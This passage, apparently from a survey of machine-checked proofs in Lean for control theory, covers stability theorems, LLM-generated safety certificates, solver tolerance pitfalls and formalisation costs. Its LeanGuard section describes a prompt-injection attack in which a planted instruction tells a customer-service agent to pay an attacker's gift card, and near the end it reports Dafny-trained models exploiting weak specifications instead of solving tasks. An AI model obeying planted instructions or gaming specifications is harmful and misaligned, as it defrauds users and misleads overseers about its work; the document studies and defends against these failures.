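$$\|u_1\|_t \le \|e_1\|_t + \gamma_2\|u_2\|_t + \beta_2, \qquad \|u_2\|_t \le \|e_2\|_t + \gamma_1\|u_1\|_t + \beta_1.$$

Inserting the second into the first and collecting the terms in $u_1$ gives

$$(1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2)\,\|u_1\|_t \le \|e_1\|_t + \gamma_2\big(\|e_2\|_t + \beta_1\big) + \beta_2 .$$

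If $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$, dividing by $1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2$ bounds $u_1$ in terms of the outside signals, and the same argument bounds $u_2$. For example, if $\gamma_1 = 2$, $\gamma_2 = 0.25$ and there is no bias, then $\|u_1\|_t \le 2\|e_1\|_t + 0.5\|e_2\|_t$. If the product is 1 or more, the argument fails, and the loop may amplify a signal on every pass, as happens when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

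Collecting the terms means subtracting $\gamma_1\gamma_2\|u_1\|_t$ from both sides, which is valid only if that quantity is finite. The theorem is therefore stated in terms of the size of signals up to time $t$, and it applies only to signals whose size up to every finite time is finite.

#### Dropping the well-posedness assumption

Textbooks usually also assume that the loop is well-posed, meaning that each pair of outside signals determines exactly one pair $u_1, u_2$. This can fail even when the gains are small. Suppose $G_1$ passes its input on unchanged, $G_2$ returns $u/2$ when $u \le 1$ and $-u/2$ when $u > 1$, and $e_2 = 0$. The gains are 1 and 0.5. For a constant outside signal $e_1 = 1$, the loop equation is $u_1 = 1 - G_2(u_1)$, which has two solutions, $u_1 = 2/3$ and $u_1 = 2$. If the signs in $G_2$ are reversed, the equation has no solution.

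Doll and Shames avoid the assumption by treating the loop as a relation, which can pair an input with any number of outputs, instead of a function, which must return exactly one. Their relation contains every pair $(e, u)$ that satisfies the loop's equations, and their theorem bounds $u$ for every pair in it. In the example, the bound is $\|u_1\|_t \le 2\|e_1\|_t$, which holds for both solutions. The algebra is the same as before, because it never relied on $u$ being unique. The idea isn't new, as Doll and Shames point out, but it made the Lean proof much simpler.

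The theorem still doesn't prove that the loop has a solution. When $G_2$ has the opposite signs, the relation contains no pair with $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 0$, so the bound holds vacuously for that input. To show that the loop works, an engineer also has to prove that a solution exists.

#### Functions defined almost everywhere

Measuring signals by their energy creates another difficulty. A signal that equals 5 at one instant and 0 at all other times has zero energy, although it isn't the zero signal. Mathematicians usually treat two signals as the same if they differ only on a set of times of total length zero. A signal is then a class of functions, so its value at a particular instant has no meaning.

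Mathlib's standard signal spaces, the $L^p$ spaces, consist of classes of functions that are equal almost everywhere. To evaluate a class at a point, Lean has to pick one function from it, and the function it picks for $f+g$ may not be the sum of those it picks for $f$ and $g$. So $(f+g)(x)$ is guaranteed to equal $f(x) + g(x)$ only at almost every $x$. Mathlib has a tactic for reasoning about "almost every", but it doesn't combine with `ring`, the tactic that proves algebraic identities automatically.

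Doll and Shames therefore use plain functions, and state separately that a function's size is finite up to any finite time. This restores ordinary algebra, but they then have to require that each component turns signals of finite size into signals of finite size, and they need a version of the norm that can be infinite. Their definition also admits components that react to a change at a single instant, which the textbook definition excludes. This only makes the theorem more general.

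### What Mathlib lacked

The largest gap that Doll and Shames found in Mathlib concerned differential equations. Mathlib had the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which proves that $\dot x = f(x)$ has a run for a short time if $f$ is locally Lipschitz. This means that, near any point, the values of $f$ at two states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Stability, however, is about all later times, and a run may not last that long. The run of $\dot x = x^2$ from $x(0) = 1$ is

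$$x(t) = \frac{1}{1-t},$$

which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1.

Mathlib had no general theorem for proving that runs last forever. For most equations, including the pendulum's, no simple formula gives the runs, so a user had to assume that a suitable Φ exists or prove it from scratch. But one of Doll and Shames's own examples is $\dot x = -rx$, whose runs are $x(t) = e^{-rt}x(0)$, so anyone can write down Φ and apply the stability theorem. Their conclusion that nobody could yet prove a result about the stability of resting points of differential equations without using `sorry` is therefore slightly too strong.

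The usual way to fill the gap is to show that the run stays in a compact set, often a sublevel set of $V$. Affeldt and colleagues proved in Coq that this is enough, using the textbook method. They suppose that the times up to which a run exists have a finite least upper bound. Any two runs from the same start agree where they overlap, so together they form one run up to that bound. Because this run stays in a compact set, they can use the local theorem to extend it past the bound, which is a contradiction.

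The definition of stability can look circular, because it refers to all later times, and proving that runs last that long may itself require stability. Affeldt and colleagues avoid this by requiring runs to stay close only for as long as they exist. If every run lasts forever, their definition agrees with the textbook one.

#### Whether the gap has closed

In September 2026, Affeldt and colleagues reported that Mathlib had the local Picard-Lindelöf theorem but no global variants. Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem* also describes its result as local existence. An earlier version of Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* proves that two global solutions with the same initial value are equal, but not that a global solution exists.

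Part of the missing theory exists in Lean. In the May 2026 talk *ODE to Joy*, Yin (2026) presented a theorem that runs last forever if runs from every starting state last at least some fixed time ε. Each run can then be extended repeatedly in steps shorter than ε. A smooth equation on a compact space, such as the surface of a sphere, always has such an ε. Ordinary space isn't compact, and $\dot x = x^2$ has no such ε because a run from $x > 0$ lasts only $1/x$. Yin and Kudryashov wrote in February that parts of their work were in Mathlib and others were under review.

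The missing theorem is standard, and other proof assistants already have it. Affeldt and colleagues have a version in Coq, and *Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2026) covers both local and global existence in Isabelle.

A Lean project can also prove global existence for its own equations. *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (Lv, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for a class of chemical reactions, building on earlier work by OpenAI. The researchers used AI models to write the Lean code. Their main theorem applies when there is some mixture in which every reaction runs at the same rate as its reverse. In that case, from any starting mixture that contains every substance, the concentrations converge to the only equilibrium they can reach.

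The convergence argument does not require solutions to be unique or to depend continuously on their initial conditions. However, the existence proof confines the concentrations with a barrier designed for reaction networks, so a control engineer could not reuse it unchanged for a pendulum.

#### Other gaps

Doll and Shames also needed Carathéodory's existence theorem, which allows the right-hand side of the equation to jump over time. A controller that switches a heater on and off produces such jumps, so an engineer needs this theorem to turn a model with states into a component with inputs and outputs. Lean's *Peano existence theorem for ODEs* lists another missing result, which guarantees a local solution when $f$ is continuous but not Lipschitz. Yin's wish list includes equations with second or higher derivatives, such as Newton's law of motion, although an engineer can rewrite Newton's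 law as a first-order system by making velocity part of the state.

Doll and Shames plan to contribute the missing pieces to Mathlib. Others are also collecting control theory in Lean. Mejari and colleagues cite two repositories of proofs from 2026, *Lean for Control* by Gokhale and Bullo and *Control Theory in Lean* by Forgione, one of Mejari's co-authors. Separate collections could recreate the split between libraries that Doll and Shames criticise in Coq.

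### Earlier work in other proof assistants

Lyapunov's theorem often proves only stability when an engineer also wants convergence. A pendulum with friction loses energy while it moves, but not at the instant when it stops at the top of a swing. Its energy never increases but doesn't always decrease, so the theorem doesn't prove that it converges. By LaSalle's principle, runs that stay in a compact set approach states from which the system can continue without $V$, here the energy, ever decreasing. The pendulum cannot stay at the top of an ordinary swing, so it must approach its resting points.

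Cohen and Rouhling proved LaSalle's principle in Coq in 2017. Their theorem assumes the existence, uniqueness and continuity of runs, so anyone who applies it has to establish these first. Rouhling's later pendulum proof uses the theorem and also makes these assumptions. Doll and Shames have since proved the principle in Lean by Cohen and Rouhling's argument, for both points and sets.

Affeldt and colleagues proved all the missing hypotheses for a real application. A humanoid robot has to estimate its tilt from noisy motion sensors, and a published method for this uses an equation for the estimation error. They proved that the error always converges either to zero or to a value corresponding to an estimate that is exactly upside down.

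The proof uses LaSalle's principle to show that a run can only accumulate at these two points. The run is continuous and stays in a compact set, so its accumulation points form a connected set, which can't consist of two separate points. The run therefore converges to one of them. Affeldt and colleagues have not yet formalised the claim that almost all runs converge to the correct estimate, but their Coq development covers every step from the equation to convergence. Doll and Shames's library has the more general stability theorem but depends on an existence theorem that Mathlib lacked.

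Researchers have also used Coq for flight and other control software. Affeldt and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that a PID controller is stable. A PID controller makes a correction proportional to the current error, as the room controller does, and adds corrections based on the accumulated error and on how fast the error is changing. Some of the researchers who wrote that proof also built VeriDrone, a Coq framework for systems that combine software with physical motion. Doll and Shames point out that VeriDrone leaves some proofs to SMT solvers such as Z3, which decide automatically whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold. A Coq proof that relies on a solver's answer without checking it has to include that answer as an assumption, which `Print Assumptions` will list.

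In 2017, Jasim and Veres proved the small-gain theorem in Isabelle. Doll and Shames mention no outside solver in connection with that proof.

KeYmaera X, the tool behind the pendulum proof that Gleirscher and colleagues explained to engineers, takes a different approach. It has its own logic, differential dynamic logic, in which a program can contain assignments, choices, loops and differential equations. A typical claim has the form "after every run of this program, the state is safe". For example:

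$$|x| \le 1 \;\rightarrow\; [\,\dot x = -x\,]\; |x| \le 1 .$$

The square brackets mean "after following this equation for any length of time". The user can prove the claim without solving the equation, because $x^2$ changes at the rate $2x\dot x = -2x^2$, which is never positive. The proof also needs no theorem about global existence, because the claim concerns only the times for which a run exists. KeYmaera X typically reduces a claim to questions of real arithmetic, here whether $-2x^2 \le 0$ for all $x$, and sends them to Mathematica or an SMT solver.

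| Work | Tool | What a user relies on besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| LaSalle's principle (Cohen and Rouhling) | Coq | Classical axioms, and hypotheses about the existence and behaviour of runs |
| Tilt estimation (Affeldt and colleagues) | Coq | Classical axioms |
| VeriDrone | Coq | SMT solvers such as Z3, for some proofs |
| Small-gain theorem (Jasim and Veres) | Isabelle | No outside solver mentioned by Doll and Shames |
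| KeYmaera X | Its own prover | Mathematica or SMT solvers, for arithmetic |
| Stability and small gain (Doll and Shames) | Lean | Lean's standard axioms and, for most differential equations, a map Φ that the user supplies |

Doll and Shames present their small trusted base as an advantage over earlier tools. The comparison is fair for VeriDrone and KeYmaera X, since a bug in Z3 or Mathematica could make a false claim look proved. It doesn't apply to the Coq proofs of LaSalle's principle and tilt estimation, which are also checked by a small kernel. The LaSalle proof does depend on its hypotheses, but readers can see these in the theorem's statement and try to prove them, as Affeldt and colleagues did nine years later. A solver's wrong answer would not be visible there.

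## Proving that a particular system is safe

Lyapunov's theorem applies to any system that has a Lyapunov function, but it doesn't provide the function. To prove that a particular system is safe, an engineer needs a general theorem that any system is safe if some function meets certain conditions. This theorem has to be proved only once. For each new system, the engineer must then find a specific function and prove that it meets those conditions.

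LLM2Cert, which Cao and colleagues published in October 2026, automates the second layer. They proved the general theorems in Lean beforehand. For each new system, a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) proposes a certificate and, if the system has controls, a control law. A program inserts the proposal into the general theorem, which gives a list of conditions to prove. The program then tests these conditions at a few thousand sample states and rejects the proposal if any condition fails.

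SMT solvers then attempt most of the remaining work by searching for counterexamples. To prove that every state with property P also has property Q, the program has a solver search for a state that has P but not Q. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists and the condition holds. If it returns "sat", it also provides a counterexample, which the language model receives before its next proposal. If the solvers run out of time or give an inconclusive answer, the model tries to write a Lean proof. It can change only the proof, not the statement, and it receives Lean's error messages after each failed attempt. The model may propose up to five certificates per system, within 40 minutes.

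### One system, four conditions

One of the systems in the study has two state variables and two controls:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3\,x_1 - 0.2\,(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2 - 0.1\,x_1^3 + u_1 .$$

A run starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point $(2,2)$. Each control must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

$$B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2, \qquad u_0 = -\frac{x_1}{1+x_1^2}, \qquad u_1 = -\frac{x_2}{1+x_2^2}.$$

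This barrier is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so the claim is that no run ever leaves that circle. The general theorem requires four conditions:

1. The controls stay within their limits. They do, because $|x|/(1+x^2)$ is never more than 1/2.
2. $B$ is at least zero at every starting state. There $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 0.36$, so $B \ge 0.64$.
3. $B$ is negative at every unsafe state. The point $(2,2)$ is about 2.83 from the origin, so every unsafe state is at least 1.82 away, and $B$ is below −2.
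4. $B$ increases along the run wherever it is zero.

The solver cvc5 proved condition 1, and Z3 proved conditions 2 and 3. Condition 4 takes more work. The rate of change of $B$ is $-2x_1\dot x_1 - 2x_2\dot x_2$, which works out as

$$\dot B = 2\left(\frac{x_1^2}{1+x_1^2} + \frac{x_2^2}{1+x_2^2}\right) + (0.2\,x_1^2 - 1.4)\,x_1x_2 + 0.4\,(1+\cos x_1)\,x_2^2 .$$

On the circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. Both denominators are then at most 2, so the first term is at least $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$. The product $x_1x_2$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and the bracket in front of it lies between −1.4 and −1.2, so the second term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. So $\dot B \ge 0.3$ everywhere on the circle, and a run that reaches the circle turns back.

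None of the solvers found this proof. Z3 and Yices don't support cosines, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. dReal handles cosines but needs bounds on the variables, and the problem allows any state in the plane. The language model then wrote the argument above in Lean. Its first attempt left out part of a lemma's name, the second used a lemma incorrectly, and the third passed.

Lean was probably not necessary here. On the circle, both variables lie between −1 and 1, so an engineer could have given dReal those bounds without weakening the condition. With a margin of 0.3 and a solver tolerance of 0.001, dReal would very likely have proved the condition.

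### Results on 105 systems

The benchmark consists of 80 systems from the literature, 11 harder variants of such systems and 14 new ones with five to ten dimensions. Cao and colleagues report that LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems, 63 with the model's first proposal and the other 18 after feedback.

An earlier system that didn't use Lean gained more from feedback. In *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of 100 problems from a single prompt, and 90 with solver feedback and a database of earlier solutions. The two results are hard to compare because LLM2Cert used a newer model and its benchmark kept only 32 of those 100 problems. Most of the others were redundant or simpler than they looked.

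To measure what Lean contributed, Cao and colleagues took the 81 successful certificates and gave the solvers alone 15 minutes for each condition. The solvers settled 59 certificates, 58 of them within 30 seconds per condition, so more time would probably not have helped much. The 22 they left unresolved all involved functions other than polynomials, such as the cosine. The worked example suggests that the solvers might have settled some of these if the question had been better posed.

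A solver-only version of LLM2Cert that also searched for its own certificates verified 57 systems, and a Lean-only version verified 60. The solvers handled polynomials quickly, but Lean could handle conditions that they couldn't.

The 24 failures don't show that those systems are unsafe. In six cases the model produced no proposal that the program could read, and most of the others ran out of time while the model was working on a Lean proof. A different certificate or a longer search might still succeed.

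### Why δ-sat is not a proof

Calculations with cosines and similar functions usually involve approximation, so dReal uses a small tolerance, δ. If it returns "unsat", there is still exactly no counterexample, but "δ-sat" means only that a counterexample exists once the conditions are loosened by δ.

For example, the function $V = x^2$ shows that the resting point of $\dot x = -x^3$ is stable, because the rate of change of $V$ is $-2x^4$, which is negative for every $x$ except 0. The solver looks for a nonzero $x$ with $-2x^4 \ge 0$, and there is none. With a tolerance of 0.001, however, it looks for $-2x^4 \ge -0.001$, which $x = 0.1$ satisfies. The solver can therefore answer "δ-sat" even though the condition holds.

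For the slightly different system $\dot x = 0.00005\,x - x^3$, the rate of change of $V$ is $0.0001\,x^2 - 2x^4$, which is positive for nonzero $x$ closer to 0 than about 0.007. The resting point is now unstable, but the solver again returns "δ-sat". The solver can return this result whether a condition is true or false, so the result neither proves nor refutes the condition. In the LLM2Cert study, eight conditions in the successful certificates received this result, and Lean later proved all eight.

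The trouble is worst near a resting point, where both $V$ and its rate of change approach zero. Some methods leave out a small region around the point. In the unstable example, $V$ decreases at every distance of 0.01 or more, so a method that ignores smaller distances would accept it. Such a check proves that runs end up within 0.01 of the resting point, which may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't prove stability. The polynomial system from the earlier Minlog example is also in the LLM2Cert benchmark, and the paper it came from had verified it only outside a disc of radius 0.01.

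A sounder remedy is to treat the region near the point separately. In *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, Liu (2025) reports that dReal returns spurious counterexamples near the origin. He proves stability in that region from the dominant terms of the equations and uses the solver only outside it.

Approximation can also happen before the solver starts. The tool that Taheri and colleagues built sometimes replaces functions with Taylor polynomials so that a solver can handle them. The proof then applies to a slightly different system from the original, unless somebody also bounds the approximation error.

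These relaxations affect comparisons between methods. Cao and colleagues ran five existing methods on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of them supports. Together, the methods verified 19 systems under their original criteria, but only 11 of those results passed a recheck with no tolerance and no excluded region. LLM2Cert verified 40 under these strict conditions.

### What a mixed proof relies on

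Solvers proved 253 of the 296 conditions in the 81 certificates, and Lean proved the other 43. For most conditions, "verified" therefore means that a user trusts cvc5, Z3, Yices or dReal, which are all much larger programs than Lean's kernel. The user also has to trust the code that translates each condition for the solvers and combines the results.

In the worked example, running `#print axioms` on the Lean proof of condition 4 lists only the three standard axioms, so a reader could miss that conditions 1 to 3 still depend on solvers. An engineer can check those conditions by hand in a few minutes, but that may not be possible in larger examples.

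Another option is to use Lean for everything. Lean alone proved every condition for 64 of the 81 certificates. It took nearly ten minutes per certificate on average, compared with about four seconds for the solvers on the ones they settled.

A solver can also supply evidence that a simpler program rechecks, as Minlog did with sums of squares. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this for linear inequalities. If a solver reports that $x + y \le 1$, $x \ge 1$ and $y \ge 1$ cannot all hold, it can supply the multipliers 1, 1 and 1 as evidence. Writing the last two inequalities as $-x \le -1$ and $-y \le -1$, multiplying each of the three by 1 and adding them gives $0 \le -1$, which is impossible. Finding the multipliers may be hard, but checking them takes only exact arithmetic with fractions, in time proportional to the size of the problem.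 Many questions about neural networks reduce to linear inequalities, though conditions that contain a cosine don't fit this form directly.

### Neural networks in Lean

An engineer usually trains a neural network in one program, exports it to another format and verifies the exported copy. If the export introduces a mistake, the proof may be about a different network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network itself in Lean, as a graph of operations with an exact mathematical meaning. The type of each array includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a network that connects layers of incompatible sizes.

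TorchLean includes a proof that backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, is correct for the supported operations. This is useful when the certificate is itself a network, because the proof that $V$ decreases requires the network's derivatives. TorchLean also models 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that networks commonly use. Other researchers had shown that an attacker can exploit rounding to defeat a robustness guarantee that assumes exact arithmetic.

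To prove something about a whole range of inputs, TorchLean computes bounds on every intermediate value. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks an interval for each value, but it loses information. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both output $x$, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. A tighter method, CROWN, finds the exact result because it tracks how each value depends on the inputs.

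The networks in the published tests are small:

| Network | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear digit classifier, 64 inputs and 10 outputs | Changing every pixel by up to 0.02 never changes the answer | Certified for 318 of 360 test images |
| Handwritten-digit networks from a standard test set | The safety property supplied with each problem | 0 of 30 with intervals, 6 of 30 with CROWN |
| Controller, width 100 | Upper bound on a training loss over a small box of inputs | About 0.187 |

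For a linear classifier, the proof is short. The correct digit's score exceeds a rival's by some margin, and changing every pixel by up to 0.02 reduces that margin by at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute differences between the two digits' weights. If the margin is larger than this bound for every rival, the answer cannot change. Each certificate covers only one image and its close neighbours, so it doesn't prove that the classifier recognises digits correctly in general.

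Programs outside Lean solved 13 of the 30 handwritten-digit problems, but their results count as TorchLean results only after Lean replays the evidence. The bound on the controller's loss is much weaker than a proof that the controlled system is stable. The search for counterexamples to its certificate took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of floating-point numbers and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

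George and colleagues call the six successes with CROWN Lean-verified, but this is weaker than a kernel-checked proof because the checking program, though written in Lean, uses the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel can't verify. They also place the code that runs on graphics processors outside the kernel, and treat its agreement with the formal definitions as an assumption to test.

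TorchLean also defines the components of large language models, including attention, so users can state theorems about them. But existing results are far from a proof that a language model's behaviour is safe, and such a proof would first require a definition of "safe".

### One theorem or a check for each action

When nobody can prove a theorem about everything an AI agent will do, engineers can check each action before it takes effect. The theorem `stays_inside`, proved before the device is switched on, covers every step of every run. A check covers only one proposed action, so the next action needs its own check.

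A series of permitted actions can still lead to an unsafe state. Suppose a vehicle is 8 metres from a wall and moving at 5 metres per step. Each step, its brakes can reduce that speed by at most 1 metre per step. A check that only asks whether the next position is short of the wall allows the vehicle to move to 3 metres away. Even with full braking, its next move is 4 metres, so it hits the wall. The rule needs to be an invariant that some available action can always preserve, such as that the vehicle can still stop in time. Checking each action against such a rule protects the whole run.

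Refusing an action works better for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because usually nothing happens if the software blocks the request. One exception is an agent that has to cancel a mistaken order.

### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), released in November, checks every request an agent makes to use a tool, such as a customer database or a payment service. In one example, an agent is exchanging a customer's purchase when it reads a planted instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the payment because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the account. The agent can't get around this by claiming the customer agreed, because LeanGuard takes its facts from the database and its own records.

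A policy written in Lean contains permissions, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permission covers the call, the call meets every applicable requirement, no prohibition applies, and no information is missing or malformed. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. LeanGuard also records a permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a once-only payment while the first payment is still in progress.

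Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the decision program allows a call exactly when the policy, read as a formula in temporal logic, permits it. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order of events. The theorem covers every policy and every history. Lean checks the proof once, when somebody builds the policy, and LeanGuard then makes each decision by running the program, without a new proof.

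The tests of LeanGuard used five Qwen models, of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. The policies had 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the policy and changed the database. They made none with it, because LeanGuard by design runs only the calls it allows. The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without LeanGuard and 70.9 per cent with it when it explained its refusals. That difference could be due to chance, though success on the retail tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points.

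A second test used a collection of attacks on agents:

| Outcome | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attacks hidden in data the agent read | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the drop in success on ordinary tasks, and probably much of the protection, came from letting the agents read records but not change them. That restriction would stop many attacks even without a theorem. The telecom results were more encouraging because ordinary tasks there rarely require changes to records. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75 per cent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. The experiments didn't test the same policy in an unproved program, so they don't show how much the proof itself contributed.

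The theorem leaves several things unchecked:

- **The agent's words.** In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the text, such as a false bill or a manipulated diagnosis.
- **The policy.** An AI model drafted the Lean rules from written policies and people corrected them. A rule that they left out or misstated would not affect the proof.
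- **The facts.** The code that reads the database has to report it correctly, and every important action has to go through LeanGuard.
- **Consent.** In the customer-service tests, another AI model decided whether the simulated customer had agreed, and it sometimes got this wrong.

LeanGuard's developers also tested a tool that repairs blocked calls. It looks for a small change that the policy allows, such as refunding the original payment method, and returns it with a kernel-checked proof. It found one for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. These proofs do concern individual actions, but the developers ran the tool only on recorded calls, so no agent has used it yet.

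### Guardrails for financial agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes a separate proof for every action. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10 per cent of the firm's available capital, and Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translates it into Lean in advance. When a trading agent proposes a trade, another program turns the trade and the current balance into a mathematical statement, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean proves that it complies with the rule. CLARA also asks for a proof with each answer, but of a different kind.

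Rashie describes a failed proof as a refutation, but a proof may exist that the attempt did not find. This error blocks a permitted trade, which is safer than allowing a prohibited one. It should rarely happen with a simple size limit.

The paper claims certainty of compliance within microseconds but reports no measurements of its own. Its figure of 5 microseconds is the average time to evaluate one request in the Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. It doesn't measure the time needed to prove a new statement about a trade.

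The main weakness, as Rashie acknowledges, is the translation. If an attacker can get a forbidden action translated into the symbol for a permitted one, Lean's proof will be valid but about the wrong action, and the trade will go through. The proposed defence is a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols. The plan begins with a trial in which Lean blocks nothing, so that the firm can compare Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers. This would give the first evidence of how often the translation goes wrong.

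## The labour of formalising, and what AI has changed

A rule that caps the size of a trade takes a few lines of Lean. A theorem from a control paper takes thousands, and until recently that labour put machine-checked proofs out of reach for most safety claims. People measure the labour in five ways, and each leaves something out:

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person-time | Months or years that people spent | Their skill, and how much they could take from existing libraries |
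| Expansion | Lines of formal text per line or page of the original | How hard the lines were to write, and how much the original leaves to its references |
| Library work | Definitions and theorems that the project had to supply first | The benefit to later projects, which get them for free |
| Computing cost | Processor time, or the text an AI model generates | Unreported failures, and the time people spend on review |
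| Upkeep | Repairs after the system or the library changes | Nothing is visible on the day the proof is finished |

Expansion, the number of lines of Lean per page of the original, is especially unreliable. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, or about 2,100 lines per page. The Lean version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, or about 100,000 per page. Wiles could cite earlier results that the Lean version had to prove, whereas the reference work starts from the foundations of its subject.

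### Baselines from before AI

The best-known historical baseline for software is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls memory and hardware, not a proof assistant's kernel). Its developers reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of C correct in Isabelle. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that time went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code as a common range for published projects.

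The usual baseline for mathematics is the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Thomas Hales formalised his proof between 2003 and 2014, after referees failed to check it completely, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. Those eleven years don't measure the total labour, because the final paper had 22 authors who worked on the project for different periods.

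Even translating a theorem's statement into Lean could be slow. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze. A team of experts spent a month on just the statement of its key intermediate theorem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the agents generated about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. At an assumed price of \$25 per million tokens, these would cost about \$150,000, not counting the text the agents read.

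Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which. An agent could prove one theorem by assuming the theorems it depended on, and leave those for other agents to prove.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements early. Because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project. Comparator and nanoda accepted the result.

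The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* contrasts the 11 days with the five-year grant that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds to formalise the same theorem. But Buzzard's project has a different aim. During the grant, it will use a more modern proof to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, and add the generally useful parts to Mathlib. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard describes spending most of 2025 with several collaborators defining one space of functions and proving it finite-dimensional. The project could have assumed that result, known since the 1960s, but Buzzard wanted the objects involved to be in Mathlib.

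### Formalisation as part of research

About 45 per cent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, according to Xena Project. The success rate is unknown because OpenAI hasn't reported how many formalisations it attempted. Xena Project has the impression that OpenAI published the papers while some formalisations were still unfinished. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

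Formalising a result can take longer than finding it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results took about three hours of computing time each to find, a figure that may not include formalising them. For its proof that Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined, OpenAI had a prose version on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. The company delayed its announcement until then, according to a statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

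Mathematicians outside the AI companies now formalise their own papers too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course in autumn 2025 and probably being its worst student. The following February a colleague suggested using language models, and within a month two of their joint papers were in Lean. About 10 hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check that the papers were formalised correctly. More than a dozen other researchers in their field have since formalised papers this way. Much of this work is in analysis, the area of mathematics that control theory relies on most. Taylor doesn't report how many people tried and gave up.

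Patel and colleagues recorded one such collaboration in detail. A mathematician using their tool Lea outlined a proof about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Lea completed the formal proof over three sessions, in which it started 38 sub-agents and the mathematician sent 28 messages. Most of the messages approved a proposed definition or approach. Only one sub-agent needed substantive correction. It had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.

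*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a larger project. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey directed AI agents on consumer subscriptions to build a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design, with proofs in Lean. Hickey reviewed the statements but none of the proofs. The project's log lists about 250 mistakes over two weeks, such as outdated citations and claims with the wrong scope, but no incorrect proofs.

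Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and calls the hardware design modest, both of which weaken the comparison with seL4. Lean-checked descriptions also produced only 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the first version submitted for manufacture. The rest came from hardware code the agents wrote directly.

In Tan's thesis experiments on verified programming, splitting each problem into parts and repairing failed proofs raised the success rate on a small set of Lean tasks from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent. On a harder set, a similar method solved only 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. Tan also trained models to write programs in Dafny, and their success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but some of the gain came because the models exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the flawed tasks, further training raised the rate from 9.7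 to 31.1 per cent. The thesis dates from May 2026 and the Dafny experiments used open models, so today's best systems would probably do better.

### What a control theorem might cost

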